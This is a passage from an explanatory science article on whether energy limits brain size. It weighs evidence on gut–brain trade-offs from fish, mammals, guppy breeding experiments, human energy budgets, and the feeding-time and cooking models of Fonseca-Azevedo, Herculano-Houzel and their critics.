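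The small sample is also a weak objection to the result. If the true correlation among primates were −0.69, a sample of 23 species would detect it about 97 per cent of the time, assuming that the species count as independent. Data quality is a more serious concern. The sample averaged fewer than two animals per species, so one unusual individual can distort a species' value, and such errors weaken any measured correlation. Navarrete and colleagues' result is strong evidence against a close link between brain and gut size in mammals, but they could have missed a weak one.

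### Fish, frogs and mountain rodents

The hypothesis has more support outside mammals. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains have smaller guts. These species also produce larger eggs and care for their young longer. In frogs, larger brains go with shorter digestive tracts, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, a 2018 review.

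The evidence from warm-blooded animals is less consistent. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* cites earlier findings that bats with larger brains had smaller testes, but that this pattern did not hold for mammals in general, and that small mammals with larger brains did not have shorter guts. The study itself examined two unrelated groups of rodents, *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*. In both, populations living high in the mountains had smaller brains than those lower down. Thin air supplies less oxygen for burning fuel, so a smaller brain may leave more for the muscles and other organs. The difference in brain size is consistent with an energy limit, although temperature and food also change with altitude.

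One possible reason the trade-off appears in cichlids but not in mammals is that mammals differ more in how much energy they take in. Suppose one species has 20 watts to divide between brain and gut, and gives 8 to the brain and 12 to the gut. Another has richer feeding grounds and gives 14 watts to each. The second species has both a larger brain and a larger gut, although in either species an extra watt for the brain would leave one less for the gut. A comparison between species reveals the trade-off only if they differ more in how they divide their energy than in how much they have. Cichlids in one lake live at similar temperatures and have similar bodies, so their energy supplies may differ less than those of a bat and a deer.

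Large-brained mammals may also have saved energy in different ways, as the expensive brain hypothesis allows, with no single organ shrinking in all of them.

Diet could also explain the fish results without a trade-off. A fish that hunts may need only a short gut because flesh is easy to digest, and a large brain because prey is hard to catch. Short guts and large brains would then occur together even if energy were unlimited. The cichlid analysis allowed for some ecological differences, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the categories researchers use for diet and habitat are coarse.

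A positive result also deserves less weight when more organs have been tested. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* lists studies that looked for trade-offs between the brain and the liver, skeletal muscle and testes as well as the gut. If biologists test five unrelated organs, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23 per cent. The gut results in fish and frogs are more persuasive than the testes result in bats, because Aiello and Wheeler had named the gut in advance.

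### A larger budget instead of a smaller gut

The expensive-tissue hypothesis was meant to explain how brains grew while the basal metabolic rate stayed the same, but later work has cast doubt on that premise. In *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution*, Isler and van Schaik (2006) used newer data on basal metabolic rate and better statistical methods, and found that mammals with larger brains for their size do have higher basal rates. The link that Venditti and colleagues found between metabolic rate and brain size is consistent with this. Much of the variation remains unexplained, but the relation suggests that at least some mammals supported larger brains by using more energy.

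Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik's expensive brain hypothesis includes a larger energy supply as one way to support a larger brain. *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, their review of comparisons between species, suggests that if better cognition is useful to almost every primate, most of the variation in relative brain size may come from differences in how well species avoid the energy burden of a larger brain. On this view, that burden limits brain size in many small-brained primates. The argument depends heavily on the premise about cognition, however, and comparisons of energy use do not show that additional cognition would be equally valuable to every species.

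Isler and van Schaik proposed that the brain's energy needs limit its size by slowing reproduction, a limit they call the gray ceiling. Primates with larger brains for their body size have longer pregnancies, nurse their young longer and mature later. Each of these delays reduces the number of offspring a female can have, and at some brain size a population can no longer replace its losses. Aiello (2025), in *The Homo erectus Female Revisited*, reports their estimate that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) with an ape's way of life would have reached this point at 600 to 700 cubic centimetres, about half the volume of a modern human brain.

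Humans got past the ceiling by having children closer together. Aiello gives the average interval between births as 1,114 days in humans and 2,013 in chimpanzees, mostly because human mothers nurse for about half as long. She calculates that a *Homo erectus* female would have used about 3.9 million kilocalories between one birth and the next on the chimpanzee schedule, and 2.4 million on the human one.

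A mother who gives birth at short intervals has to provide for several dependent children at once, which is hard to do alone. Innovations Report's *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain* quotes Isler's explanation that ape mothers, who get no help, can raise only one offspring every five to eight years, whereas humans share the care of children. She and her colleagues also cite a year-round supply of good food, such as tubers or meat, and efficient upright walking. More recent work by Song and colleagues relates brain size across vertebrates to how much parents invest in their young, and gives a similar role to the energy that offspring receive from others.

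If this is right, energy limited brain size in apes that live as apes do, and a change in behaviour raised that limit. A species could then remove much of the constraint by changing how it obtains and shares food, without changes to its brain or any other organ.

### Measuring human and ape budgets

Biologists can measure whether humans have a larger energy budget than other apes. For a long time they estimated an animal's total energy expenditure by adding its basal rate to the energy used in each activity. The doubly labelled water method avoids this guesswork and works on animals that move freely.

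The subject drinks water that contains two harmless heavy isotopes, deuterium (a form of hydrogen) and oxygen-18. Deuterium leaves the body only in water, mainly as urine and sweat. Oxygen-18 leaves in water too, but also in exhaled carbon dioxide, because oxygen atoms pass back and forth between body water and dissolved carbon dioxide. Oxygen-18 therefore disappears faster, and the difference indicates how much carbon dioxide the body produces:

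carbon dioxide per day = (body water ÷ 2) × (daily loss rate of oxygen-18 − daily loss rate of deuterium)

Both quantities are in moles, and the equation divides by two because each molecule of carbon dioxide contains two oxygen atoms. To illustrate with round numbers, a person with 40 litres of body water, or about 2,220 moles, might lose 12 per cent of the oxygen-18 and 10 per cent of the deuterium each day. The equation then gives 1,110 × 0.02, or 22 moles of carbon dioxide a day, which is about 500 litres. On a mixed diet, each litre represents roughly 5.7 kilocalories, so the person uses about 2,800 kilocalories a day.

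The result depends on a small difference between two rates, so small errors matter. If a laboratory overestimates the loss of oxygen-18 by 1 per cent in this example, its estimate of energy use is 6 per cent too high. Laboratories also have to correct for heavy isotopes evaporating less readily than light ones. *A standard calculation methodology for human doubly labeled water studies* (Speakman, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) sets out a common procedure.

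Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, used the method to compare humans with all the other great apes. According to Research Features, a science magazine, they measured 141 people and 56 captive apes. After allowing for body size and physical activity, they found that humans used considerably more energy than any of the others:

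| Compared with | Apes measured | Additional human use (kilocalories a day) | In watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 35 | about 400 | 19 |
| Gorillas | 10 | about 635 | 31 |
| Orangutans | 11 | about 820 | 40 |

A human brain weighs nearly a kilogram more than a chimpanzee's. Oxygen measurements imply that brain tissue uses 12 watts per kilogram, so the additional tissue uses about 240 kilocalories a day. An extra 400 kilocalories a day would supply that and leave some for faster reproduction, without requiring a smaller gut.

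The size of the human energy surplus depends on how one corrects for differences between bodies. Aiello's 2025 paper gives two equations based on doubly labelled water measurements, one for humans and one for chimpanzees and bonobos, and applies both to a 52-kilogram *Homo erectus* female. The human equation implies about 2,120 kilocalories a day and the chimpanzee equation about 1,960, a difference too small to meet the brain's additional needs. Unlike the regression of Pontzer and colleagues, these equations do not adjust separately for physical activity. So the evidence for a larger human energy budget is good, but it does not rule out an energy saving in the gut as well.

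Pontzer told Cosmos that the difference comes mainly from a higher basal metabolic rate, not more activity. The evidence for this part of the claim is thinner. Pontzer and colleagues acknowledge that the available basal rates for chimpanzees come mainly from 1930s measurements of animals aged 2 months to 15 years. They had a basal rate for only one orangutan, a juvenile, and none for gorillas. Extending their chimpanzee equation to a 65-kilogram adult gives 73 watts, compared with 90.6 watts for a man of that weight in Aiello and Wheeler's table. The 17-watt gap is more than enough to power a larger brain, but it depends on extrapolating from young animals.

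Body composition helps to reconcile this with the older claim that the human basal rate is ordinary. Fat uses very little energy, and humans have more of it than other apes. Two 65-kilogram bodies that each use 90 watts at rest have the same rate per kilogram of body weight. But if one is 10 per cent fat and the other 25 per cent, the fatter body uses 20 per cent more power per kilogram of lean tissue. Comparing species by total weight alone can therefore make the human rate look average even when it is high for the amount of lean tissue.

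Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, included this correction in a broader comparison. They divided each measured metabolic rate by the rate expected for a mammal of the same size and body composition at the same environmental temperature, and controlled for evolutionary relatedness. Earlier analyses had suggested that primates use unusually little energy, but Yegian and colleagues found that the total rates of nonhuman primates were as expected. Human rates were exceptionally high at rest, in activity and overall. The human data included several small-scale societies, so modern city life cannot explain the result.

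Yegian and colleagues also found that other primates face a trade-off between energy used at rest and energy used in activity, which humans seem to avoid. A body that uses more energy has to get rid of more heat, and Harvard Gazette's *How humans evolved to be ‘energetically unique’* (2024) attributes the human exception to sweating. In 2026, physiologists were still debating whether people who become more active use less energy at rest. If they do, total daily energy use is fairly fixed within a species, even though it differs between species.

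Anatomy offers some independent support for a larger human energy budget. *The aorta in humans and African great apes, and cardiac output* estimates how much blood the heart pumps from the width of the aorta where it leaves the heart. For their body mass, humans have wider aortas than chimpanzees and gorillas. The aorta also leaves an impression on the vertebrae of humans and Neanderthals that is absent in great apes, so fossils might eventually show when the change happened. However, width is only a rough guide to blood flow, and an aorta suited to hard running would look much the same as one suited to a high resting metabolism.

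These findings have changed Aiello's view, making the smaller gut one contributor among several. In 2025 she accepted that humans have the highest total energy expenditure for their size among the great apes, and described the older additive equations, including the one behind her own work, as essentially wrong. She also cited researchers who studied modern hunter-gatherers and consider the higher rate at which people obtain food more important than savings such as a smaller gut.

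### Cause and effect

Even a perfect correlation between energy and brain size would not establish the order of events. Better food may have come first and allowed brains to grow. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes other ways a species might support a larger brain, including one in which greater cognitive ability came first, made foraging more efficient and so allowed the gut to shrink. Aiello considers it more likely that brains, bodies, diet and cooperation increased together, each making further change in the others possible. Living species show only the end points of these histories, so comparing them cannot reveal whether a lineage's gut shrank before its brain grew.

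Sample size is another obstacle. Many of the traits at issue, such as very large brains, cooking, shared child care and a high metabolic rate, occur together only in humans, so a statistical model cannot separate their effects. Data on other primates are also limited. According to *The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines*, biologists had measured daily energy expenditure in only 18 primate species by 2021, counting chimpanzees and bonobos as one.

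Correlations across species also cannot show whether brain size is limited by the energy available or by how useful a larger brain would be. A species could have both a large brain and a high energy intake because its diet became richer, or because a new use for intelligence made extra foraging worthwhile. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) point out a similar weakness in research on the benefits of cognition, where most tests also rely on correlations.

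Testing whether a larger brain itself forces an animal to use less energy elsewhere requires enlarging the brain and observing the rest of the animal. Breeders can do this with fish. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) studied guppies bred for large brains, which had smaller guts than guppies bred for small brains.

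## Experiments on the cost of brains

Unlike researchers who compare species, experimenters can change an animal's brain or food and observe the effects. If two groups of guppies from the same stock are bred differently but kept in identical tanks on identical food, any difference between them must come from the breeding or from chance. Finding the same difference in several separate populations makes chance an unlikely explanation.

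### Breeding guppies for brain size

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, reported the first results from a breeding programme in Sweden. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they first let each pair produce at least two broods and kept the young. They started with three populations of 75 pairs each. Within each population, they used a regression to predict brain mass from body length, scored every parent by how far its brain mass was above or below the prediction, and added the two mates' scores. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line and offspring of the bottom quarter a small-brained one, which made six lines. In later generations, the team bred from the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each direction and never mated full siblings.

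After two generations, relative brain size differed between the lines by 9 per cent in females and 7.7 per cent in males, while adult body size stayed the same, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) reported a 15.4 per cent difference in the fifth generation, with an 11.9 per cent difference in the number of neurons.

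The drawbacks appeared just as quickly. Large-brained fish had smaller guts than small-brained fish, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring.

To test whether the extra tissue was useful, the researchers put a card with two symbols on one side of a female's tank and a card with four on the other, with food beside only one. After training, they showed the cards without food and recorded which side she swam to first. Large-brained females learned the association better.

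The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted this interpretation, because small-brained fish might have fed less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food and all of them ate every day, which largely answers the first objection. To address the second, they tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect of brain size had a p-value of 0.006 in trained fish and 0.192 in untrained ones, and two groups with the same underlying bias could easily produce those results.

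Later tests on the same lines found benefits in some tasks and none in others. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned a maze faster than small-brained males when the reward was a female. Boussard and colleagues trained 96 females to push aside a red or a yellow disc for food, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. Brain size did not significantly affect how well the fish learned the first colour (98 per cent correct against 93 on the last day), and neither group got better at switching with practice. Large-brained females did improve faster within each five-day round. They also made more errors straight after a switch, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as better memory of the previous rule, although a more persistent habit would produce much the same pattern.

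Large-brained female guppies also had a survival advantage of 13.5 per cent when they lived with predators, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. Without predators, small-brained fish lived longer. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept fish in individual tanks with about as much food as they could eat. Large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, about 18 per cent less than the 1,274 days for small-brained fish, and all three replicates showed the same trend. Large-brained fish also had a weaker first line of immune defence, according to *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*. However, *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found no trade-off between brain size and the traits that males use to attract mates.

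### Did the smaller gut save energy?

The guppy results show that breeding for a larger brain has drawbacks. They don't show that energy is the reason, because by 2019 the researchers had not measured the metabolic rates of the two kinds of fish.

In the 2015 study, Kotrschal and colleagues tested whether fish with larger brains and smaller guts compensated by eating more or digesting food more efficiently. They counted the food pellets that fish ate, and compared the energy in the food with the energy left in the faeces. Neither appetite nor digestive efficiency differed significantly between large-brained and small-brained fish. But large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per feeding and small-brained ones 37.4, each with a standard error of 7.3, and the experiment was too small to tell whether this difference of a quarter was real. Large-brained females grew more slowly in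 their first ten weeks, though the survivors were the same size as small-brained females at two years. Slower early growth fits an energy shortage, and resembles the slow growth of human children while their brains use the most energy. Large-brained males showed no such delay, even though their guts had shrunk more.

A rough calculation also complicates the energy explanation. Suppose that a guppy's brain uses 5 per cent of its resting energy and its gut 10 per cent (illustrative round numbers). In males, a brain 7.7 per cent larger would then raise the fish's resting energy use by about 0.4 per cent, while a gut 20 per cent smaller would lower it by 2 per cent, five times as much as needed to offset the larger brain. Perhaps the remaining energy went into other tissues, or some of the genes that enlarge the brain also shrink the gut during development, for reasons unrelated to energy.

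In a second breeding experiment, researchers selected guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, instead of a larger brain overall. These fish did better in several cognitive tests, yet *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (2025) notes that studies of these lines have reported no trade-off with gut size or reproduction. This is the nearest thing to a failure to repeat the 2013 result, but it doesn't directly contradict it. Enlarging one region adds less tissue than enlarging the whole brain, so any trade-offs may have been too small to detect. The result suggests that evolution can sometimes improve cognition with little trade-off by enlarging only the region that matters for a task.

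### Mice with a larger energy budget

Aiello, whose hypothesis the guppies seemed to support, was wary of extending the result to other animals. She said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she would like to see similar work in mammals such as mice. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (2022) described similar work in mice, but they came from lines selected for high or low basal metabolic rate, not for brain size.

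*Determinants of intra-specific variation in basal metabolic rate* reports a 40 per cent difference in basal rate between the two bred lines. By the 31st generation the high-rate mice had small intestines 34 per cent larger, but their brains were not significantly larger. They still learned faster which of two bottles held sugar water, and also learned faster to avoid a bottle of bitter quinine. They didn't drink more sugar water or move around the cage more than other mice, so thirst and restlessness don't explain the result. In slices of their hippocampus, a region important for memory, the connections between neurons also strengthened more after a burst of stimulation.

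These mice had larger guts and learned better, the opposite of what a strict trade-off between gut and cognition would predict. An important weakness is that the experiment had only one high-rate line and one low-rate line, and random genetic change can make any two lines diverge. The researchers estimated how much divergence chance would produce, and the difference in synaptic strengthening was far larger. They tested only females, all on one diet, so they could not test Aiello's idea that better food lets the gut shrink.

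The mouse results suggest that a larger energy budget can go with better learning in a brain of the same size. They don't rule out an effect of extra energy on brain size, because breeders chose the parents by metabolic rate, so a larger brain gave a mouse no advantage in producing the next generation. In the toy model of brain size, the cost c may have fallen while the benefit k of more tissue was zero.

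### Saving energy in a hungry brain

When food is scarce, a mouse can run part of its brain on less energy. Padamsey and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of mice and recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In hungry mice, each excitatory signal let less current into the receiving neuron, because the receptors at the synapse passed fewer ions when they opened. The neuron had fewer ions to pump back out, so it used less ATP.

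Smaller currents would normally make a neuron fire less. The neurons compensated by raising their input resistance and by resting at a voltage closer to the firing threshold. If the current falls by a fifth, a resistance one quarter higher restores the original response (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The neurons therefore fired at about the same rate as those of well-fed mice but used less energy.

The saving made the neurons less precise. Higher resistance also amplifies random fluctuations in current, so they are more likely to make a neuron near its threshold fire. Neurons in this area normally respond best to edges at a particular angle. In hungry mice they responded to a wider range of angles, and the animals got worse at telling similar patterns apart.

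The loss of precision came with a fall in leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue that normally falls as fat reserves shrink. Precision returned to normal when the researchers gave the mice leptin, so the body probably lowers the quality of vision when reserves are low, and it is unlikely that the neurons had simply run out of fuel. This suggests that the last bit of visual precision is worth the energy it uses only to a well-fed mouse. The result is some of the most direct evidence that energy limits what a mammal's cortex does, although it concerns how a brain runs rather than how large it grows.

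The finding also qualifies the claim that starving animals cannot reduce the brain's energy supply. They apparently can in one area of the cortex, within limits. But the 2022 experiment used males, and a 2024 follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, reports that the effect of food restriction on the cortex depends on sex.

### Memory in starving flies

Learning can use enough energy to shorten an insect's life. Classical conditioning teaches an animal to associate one stimulus with another, such as a smell with an electric shock. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* describes experiments in which researchers trained fruit flies this way and then starved them. The trained flies died 20 per cent faster than starved flies that had not been trained. Flies with access to food ate much more after learning.

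The effect on survival seems to depend on the type of memory. Flies can store what they learn in a long-term form, which lasts but takes a lot of energy, or in a form that takes less energy but usually fades within four days. The less demanding form had no significant effect on survival, so the stress of training probably doesn't explain the early deaths. Starved flies also stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events, much as hungry mice lose some visual precision. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* cites similar findings in honeybees, whose memory worsens when they are short of energy.

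A hard mental task raises the human brain's power consumption by perhaps 2 per cent, so a single lesson is unlikely to bring starvation noticeably closer. Energy use that matters to a fly, which has tiny reserves, may be trivial for an animal that carries kilograms of fat.

### Microbes from large-brained primates

Most of these experiments changed an animal's genes or food, but *The primate gut microbiota contributes to interspecific differences in host metabolism* (Mallott, Kuthyar and colleagues, 2024) describes one that changed its gut microbes. The team, led by Katherine Amato and including Kuzawa, gave mice raised without microbes the gut microbes of primates with larger or smaller brains for their size. Microbes from the larger-brained primates shifted the mice towards producing and using energy, while those from the smaller-brained primates shifted them towards storing it as fat.

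Because the mice were otherwise alike, the microbes must have caused the difference. A change in gut microbes might therefore have helped a primate lineage supply more energy to its brain without a smaller gut or extra food. The result also fits Navarrete and colleagues' finding that large-brained mammals tend to carry less fat, although humans are an exception.

It is much less clear that the microbes differ because of their hosts' brain size. With only three donor species, any other difference between them, such as diet, could account for the result. The experiment also doesn't show whether the large brain or the microbes came first, since a large-brained primate that eats rich food may acquire these microbes because of its diet. Energy that the body burns instead of storing also doesn't necessarily reach the brain.

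### From guppies to humans

The change in humans was far larger than any in these experiments. By Aiello and Wheeler's figures, the human brain is 2.9 times as heavy as expected for a primate of our size, and the gut is 59 per cent of its expected mass. If guppies kept trading gut for brain at the rate of the first two generations until their brains were 2.9 times as large, females would keep 36 per cent of their original gut and males only 4 per cent. Either the rate changes as brains grow, or human ancestors found most of the energy elsewhere. A breeding experiment can use only the genetic variation already in its stock, whereas hominins had millions of years to change their diet and begin sharing food.

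The brain's share of the body's energy also differs between species. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (2025) reports that a mouse's brain takes about 8 per cent of its basal metabolic rate, less than half the human share. Enlarging the brain by a tenth would therefore use another 0.8 per cent of a mouse's resting energy but 2 per cent of a human's. Fish differ from humans even more, since they don't burn fuel to keep warm. The trade-off between gut and brain is the result least likely to apply to humans, because it is absent in the 100 mammals and in the selected mice. The finding that hungry mice save energy in the cortex is more likely to apply, because all mammals have a cortex and its neurons work in much the same way.

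We may learn more about evolution from how quickly the guppies responded than from the size of any one cost. Breeders enlarged the fish's brains in two generations, so wild guppies evidently carry the genetic variation for larger brains. If larger brains had been a net advantage in Trinidad's streams, natural selection could have produced them, so the usual size probably reflects a balance of costs and benefits, not a physical limit. To learn whether costs or benefits matter more, researchers could give guppies unlimited food for many generations, keep the predators, and let the fish choose their own mates. If brains grew under those conditions, costs had been limiting their size, but if they stayed the same size, the limit was probably that larger brains brought too little benefit.

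## Models of feeding time and neuron number

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated whether primates that eat only raw food could eat enough to support a given brain. They concluded that such an animal would not have enough hours in the day to feed both a very large body and a very large number of neurons, and that human ancestors probably escaped this limit by cooking.

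### A day's feeding on raw food

The model sets a primate's daily energy needs equal to the energy it can eat:

70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N = H × 25.352 × M^0.526

M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons in billions, and H is the number of hours the animal feeds each day. Both sides are in kilocalories a day. The term 70 × M^0.75 is the body's energy use, given by Kleiber's law, a standard formula for basal metabolic rate. The term 6 × N is the brain's energy use, at Herculano-Houzel's fixed rate of 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. On the right, 25.352 × M^0.526 is the energy the animal takes in per hour of feeding, estimated from a curve fitted to 11 primate species, from marmosets to gorillas.

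The limit comes from the difference between the two exponents. A primate four times as heavy as another needs 2.8 times as much energy for its body but takes in only 2.1 times as much per hour of feeding. It therefore has to feed about a third longer, even without counting the energy its brain uses.

A gorilla and a human on raw food work out like this:

| | Gorilla | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass (M) | 124.7 kg | 70 kg |
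| Neurons (N) | 33.4 billion | 86 billion |
| Body's needs (kilocalories a day) | 2,612 | 1,694 |
| Brain's needs (kilocalories a day) | 200 | 516 |
| Total needs (kilocalories a day) | 2,812 | 2,210 |
| Intake per hour of feeding (kilocalories) | 321 | 237 |
| Hours of feeding needed (H) | 8.8 | 9.3 |

The gorilla's brain accounts for about 37 minutes of its feeding day, and the human brain for more than two hours. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel report the same 8.8 hours for gorillas and more than 9 for *Homo sapiens*. (They also subtract the brain's mass from M in the first term, which shortens the human day by only about 0.1 hours.)

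Wild gorillas feed for almost 8 hours a day on average and for 10 at most. With H fixed, the equation gives the largest number of neurons that a body of each size can support:

| Body mass | Neurons at 8 hours a day | Neurons at 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 53 billion | 99 billion |
| 50 kg | 45 billion | 111 billion |
| 70 kg | 34 billion | 112 billion |
| 100 kg | 12 billion | 107 billion |
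| 125 kg | none | 99 billion |

If primates can feed for at most 8 hours a day, there is a sharp trade-off between body size and neuron number. A 70-kilogram primate can support about as many neurons as a gorilla has, well under half the human number, and above about 115 kilograms the body alone uses all the food. If the limit is 10 hours, the trade-off almost disappears, and a human could support more neurons than humans have on raw food. The conclusion that raw food could not support a human brain therefore depends on the true limit being nearer 8 hours than 10.

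Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel support the lower figure with evidence from living apes. Gorillas that lose feeding time to heavy rain make it up by resting less. Orangutans, which also feed for about 8 hours a day, lose weight when food is scarce. Those on Borneo, where the food is poorer, have smaller braincases than those on Sumatra. These observations suggest that great apes often have little energy to spare, but they don't rule out that a hominin could have fed for a ninth hour if it needed to.

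The same equation gives estimates for extinct species. *Australopithecus afarensis*, *Paranthropus boisei* and *Homo habilis* would each have needed to feed for 7.3 to 7.5 hours a day, about as long as living great apes do. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than 8 hours, and Neanderthals more than 9. These figures suggest that feeding time first became a problem with *Homo erectus*, although the neuron numbers and body masses of fossil species are also estimates.

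Intake per hour is the weakest part of the model because nobody measured it. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated each species' needs from Kleiber's law and divided them by its published feeding hours. The curve therefore shows how long primates of different sizes feed, converted into kilocalories on the assumption that they eat just enough to meet their basal needs. The model reproduces the feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans (5.5, 6.8 and 7.2 hours), but those times were used to build the curve, so the agreement is hardly an independent test. The model is also off by an hour for the gorilla, whose published average is 7.8 hours.

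### The case for cooking

A human would have to get about 17 per cent more energy from each hour of feeding to fit a 9.3-hour feeding day into 8 hours. The primatologist Richard Wrangham had already argued, most fully in his book *Catching Fire* (2009), that cooking gave human ancestors this kind of gain. Heat makes food easier to chew, digest and absorb, so the same root or piece of meat yields more energy in less time. Living great apes prefer cooked food to raw, which suggests that early hominins would have eaten it willingly. Wrangham and his colleagues also found that mice gained more energy from cooked tubers and meat than from raw.

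Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel present their model as support for Wrangham. They accept that raw meat may have added energy to the diet earlier, but point out that it is hard to chew. They argue that cooking also made a large brain more useful. A hominin that no longer spent most of the day eating had time for social life and other demanding activities in which extra neurons could improve its chances of survival. In the toy model of brain size, cooking lowered the cost c and raised the benefit k.

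Wrangham also worked on a separate estimate, based on body mass and the feeding times of wild primates, that humans would have to feed for 48 per cent of the day if they ate as other primates do. People spend far less time feeding. This is good evidence that humans get their energy unusually quickly, but it doesn't show that cooking is the reason. A gain of 17 per cent is modest, and better tools or richer raw food might also have supplied it.

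### Which assumption produces the nine hours

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, objected that the intake curve came from primates that live mostly on fruit and other plant food. (They count ten species, where the 2012 paper lists 11.) Early hominins also ate meat and seeds. The reply therefore replaces the curve with a constant, Q, the kilocalories gained per hour of foraging whatever the animal's size:

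H × Q = 103 × ((1 − r) × M)^0.75 + 6 × N

Here r is the brain's share of body mass, about 0.02 in humans. The constant rises from 70 to 103 because Cornélio and colleagues assume a moderately active hominin that uses 1.55 times its basal rate. A 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons then needs 2,455 kilocalories for the body and 516 for the brain, or 2,971 in all. At 500 kilocalories an hour, one of the values they test, that takes 5.9 hours. (Their text gives 5 hours for 100 billion neurons, but their equation gives about 6.)

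Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters:

| Daily needs (kilocalories) | Intake per hour (kilocalories) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,210 (at rest) | 237 (primate curve) | 9.3 |
| 2,971 (active) | 237 (primate curve) | 12.5 |
| 2,971 (active) | 349 (curve recalculated for active primates) | 8.5 |
| 2,971 (active) | 500 (Cornélio and colleagues) | 5.9 |
| 2,210 (at rest) | 500 (Cornélio and colleagues) | 4.4 |

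The third row is included because the original curve was derived from basal needs. If every primate uses more energy than its basal rate, every primate must also eat more per hour, and the human feeding day is only slightly shorter than before. Almost all the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about whether a hominin could gather 500 kilocalories an hour. Making intake independent of body mass does not by itself shorten the human feeding day, since a human gathering a flat 250 kilocalories an hour would need nearly 12 hours.

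Making hourly food intake independent of body mass does change the trade-off between body and brain. On the primate curve, a lighter gorilla takes in less food per hour, so losing 10 kilograms would free enough energy for only about 6 billion more neurons. With a flat rate, it eats as much as before. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a gorilla that slimmed from 110 to 100 kilograms could then go from 33 billion neurons to 60 billion on the same 3,695 kilocalories a day.

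They conclude that a trade-off between body and brain is unlikely. But their equation still contains one, although each added neuron requires giving up much less body weight. If gorillas could nearly double their neurons by giving up a tenth of their weight, why didn't they? Perhaps a large body benefits a gorilla more than the extra neurons would, in which case its brain size is limited less by energy than by how much those neurons would help.

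Cornélio and colleagues cite modern hunter-gatherers as evidence that hominins could obtain 500 kilocalories an hour. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Kalahari Bushmen forage for 3 to 5 hours a day and obtain 2,140 to 3,000 kilocalories, which implies between 430 and 1,000 an hour. But these people have modern brains and cook their food, so they don't show that *Homo erectus* could do as well on raw food. Their foraging hours may also not be comparable to apes' feeding hours, because apes mostly eat as they forage, while people bring food home and prepare it.

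Cornélio and colleagues think that early hominins raised their energy intake by eating meat and seeds and using stone tools. Evidence that hominins ate meat and seeds goes back more than 2 million years, and cutting or pounding food with simple tools reduces chewing. This explanation doesn't depend on fire, but nobody has measured how much energy an hour of such foraging would have brought in.

They also repeated the meat half of Wrangham's mouse experiment, feeding adult males either raw or roasted beef for four days. The two groups' weights changed by similar amounts, although the mice on roasted beef ate more. This casts doubt on the claim that cooking adds energy to meat, but weight change over four days is a crude measure of the energy in food. The team did not test whether cooking adds energy to tubers.

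### Fire and the fossil record

If cooking enabled the brain growth seen in *Homo erectus*, hominins must have been cooking by about 2 million years ago. Cornélio and colleagues reviewed the archaeological evidence and graded each site by how clearly it connected burning with human bones or tools. As the record stood in 2016, it looked like this:

| Time | Evidence of controlled fire | Brain volume of hominins |
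|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million years ago | None | 800–880 cubic centimetres (*Homo ergaster*) |
| 1.4–1.55 million years ago | Very weak (Koobi Fora and Chesowanja, Kenya) | 880–1,030 (*Homo erectus* fossils from 1.5 to 1.6 million years ago, excluding one of 855) |
| About 1 million years ago | Weak (Wonderwerk and Swartkrans, South Africa) | 780–1,100 (*Homo erectus*) |
| 790,000 years ago | Strong (hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel) | 1,100–1,150 (*Homo antecessor*) |
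| From about 450,000 years ago | Widespread | 1,200–1,500 (Neanderthals) |

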